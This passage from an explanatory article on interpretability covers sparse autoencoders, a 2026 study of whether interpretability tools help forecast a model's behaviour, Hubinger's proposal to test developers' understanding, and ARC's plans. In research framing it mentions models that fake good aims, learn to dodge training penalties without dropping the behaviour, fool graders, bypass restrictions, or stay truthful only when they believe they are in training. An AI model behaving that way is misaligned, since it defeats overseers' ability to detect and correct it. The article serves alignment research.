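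The theorem is more useful as a limit on learners. If the training data don't determine the causal structure, no learner can be robust to the whole class of shifts. For example, data about X-ray films and diagnoses may fit both "the disease causes the shadow" and "the shadow causes the disease". Drawing a shadow on a film should leave the diagnosis unchanged in the first case but may change it in the second. A learner with only those data needs another assumption to choose between the two.

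### Explanations can fail after a shift

If developers can't predict what a model will do from its observed behaviour, they might try to inspect the model directly. Richens and Everitt describe an encouraging experiment in which a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board internally. When researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards outside the training distribution.

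However, researchers also check explanations on particular inputs. If they tested the network that learned x XOR y only on photos with a red pixel, the explanation "it outputs the animal" would match every output, but it would be wrong about every photo with a yellow pixel.

A similar problem arises with real networks, which researchers often explain by building simpler versions that are easier to understand. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared such versions with the original networks. The two behaved alike on inputs from the training distribution, but the simplified versions were less faithful on other inputs, such as programming languages missing from the training data. The simplified version often generalised worse than the original, in which case a developer who relied on it would underestimate how well the original generalises.

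*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same concern about sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as features that people can interpret more easily. A sparse autoencoder may contain features and circuits that the original model lacks, because different computations can produce the same output. Finding no sign of deception in the sparse autoencoder is far from a guarantee that the original model isn't deceptive.

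An incomplete explanation can still give good predictions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found that certain attention patterns, visible on ordinary inputs, predicted which rule a model would follow on new kinds of bracket string, even when experiments suggested that the patterns made the model less likely to follow that rule. The predictions therefore relied on a correlation across a large group of models, and using the patterns to judge a different kind of model means assuming that the same correlation holds there. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) expresses hope that a model's internals can be used to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but says that detecting failures of generalisation remains a significant challenge for current methods.

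### A test of three interpretability tools

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a language model's internal activity help predict its behaviour. The research came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which often uses such tools to evaluate its own models.

The group first built an automated system to find unexpected behaviour. It collected 30 responses to each prompt, flagged anything odd, then edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. In one case, the Gemma model wrote faulty code, apparently because of a function's misleading parameter names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

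The main test used Claude Opus 4.8 as the forecaster. It was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and it estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the model's internal activity in ordinary language. None of the three improved the forecasts. This held for two target models and three families of forecaster, and after attempts to make better use of the tools.

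The forecaster used what the tools reported. In the coding example, one tool's description of what the model was doing helped it identify the misleading names. But other cases, where the tool missed the relevant fact or gave misleading information, offset such successes. The reports usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the conversation. They almost never included whether one caused the other, which the forecaster needed to know to make a forecast.

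This is a fairly strong result about current tools in the setting the group tested. It doesn't show that knowing a mechanism is useless, because none of the tools provides anything like the step-by-step account of modular addition. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their test differs from practical use. Most of the behaviours they tested were simple, but investigators often care about complicated ones, such as a model trying to fool a grader, which might be easier to see in the model's internal activity. The effect of a prompt edit is also easy to measure directly, whereas investigators usually turn to these tools when they have no such check. The group therefore tested the tools on a different distribution from the one in which they would be most important.

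Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity. This applies even to claims about what a model believed. If investigators report that a model bypassed a restriction because it thought it was allowed to, readers will be reassured by the implication that it would otherwise have obeyed.

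The experiments also provided training data. Two Qwen models trained on the measured effects of edits became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their own answers, although their training included no examples with hints. This may be a practical way to forecast behaviour, but it relies on the forecasting skill itself generalising.

### Evaluating the developer's understanding

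Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that evaluations should test both how a model behaves and how well its developers understand it. Developers would have to explain what sort of model they had trained and why training produced it. The standard would become stricter as models became more capable.

Hubinger's argument starts from a difference between abilities and aims. If a model hides an ability, further training on the relevant task will usually bring it out, because training penalises failure at the task. A model that only pretends to have good aims already does well on tests of its aims, so training has nothing to correct. Detecting the pretence would mean outwitting a capable model. He thinks it could be easier to prevent such a model from arising, but that requires understanding what training does.

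He admits that nobody knows how developers could prove that they understand a model. One possible test is causal scrubbing, which scrambles the internal activity that should not matter if an explanation is correct, then checks whether the behaviour stays the same. But the explanation "every part of the model matters" would pass, because it leaves nothing to scramble. Another idea is to ask developers to remove an unwanted behaviour only by deleting training examples. Success would be good evidence that they knew where the behaviour came from, but retraining a large model for each test would cost too much.

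In *Returning to ARC*, his 2026 announcement that he was rejoining the organisation as director, Paul Christiano describes how far developers are from such understanding: "we have only very crude tools to control how models generalize". Developers can penalise bad behaviour in training, but the model may learn to avoid the penalty instead of the behaviour. He sees no way to penalise this outcome by training on behaviour alone, because such a model behaves well wherever it predicts a penalty.

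As an example of the missing knowledge, he says that anyone can give GPT-5.6 a set of random maths problems and measure how many it solves, but nobody can calculate that number by analysing how the model works. He argues that without knowing why a model succeeds, developers can't tell which change in its inputs would make it fail.

ARC plans to look for explanations of how networks behave in training, use them to predict behaviour on other inputs, and then train models against those predictions. An explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation. But he puts the chance that anyone can find them for large networks with reasonable resources below 50%. He gives ARC about a 10%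 chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers unnecessary.
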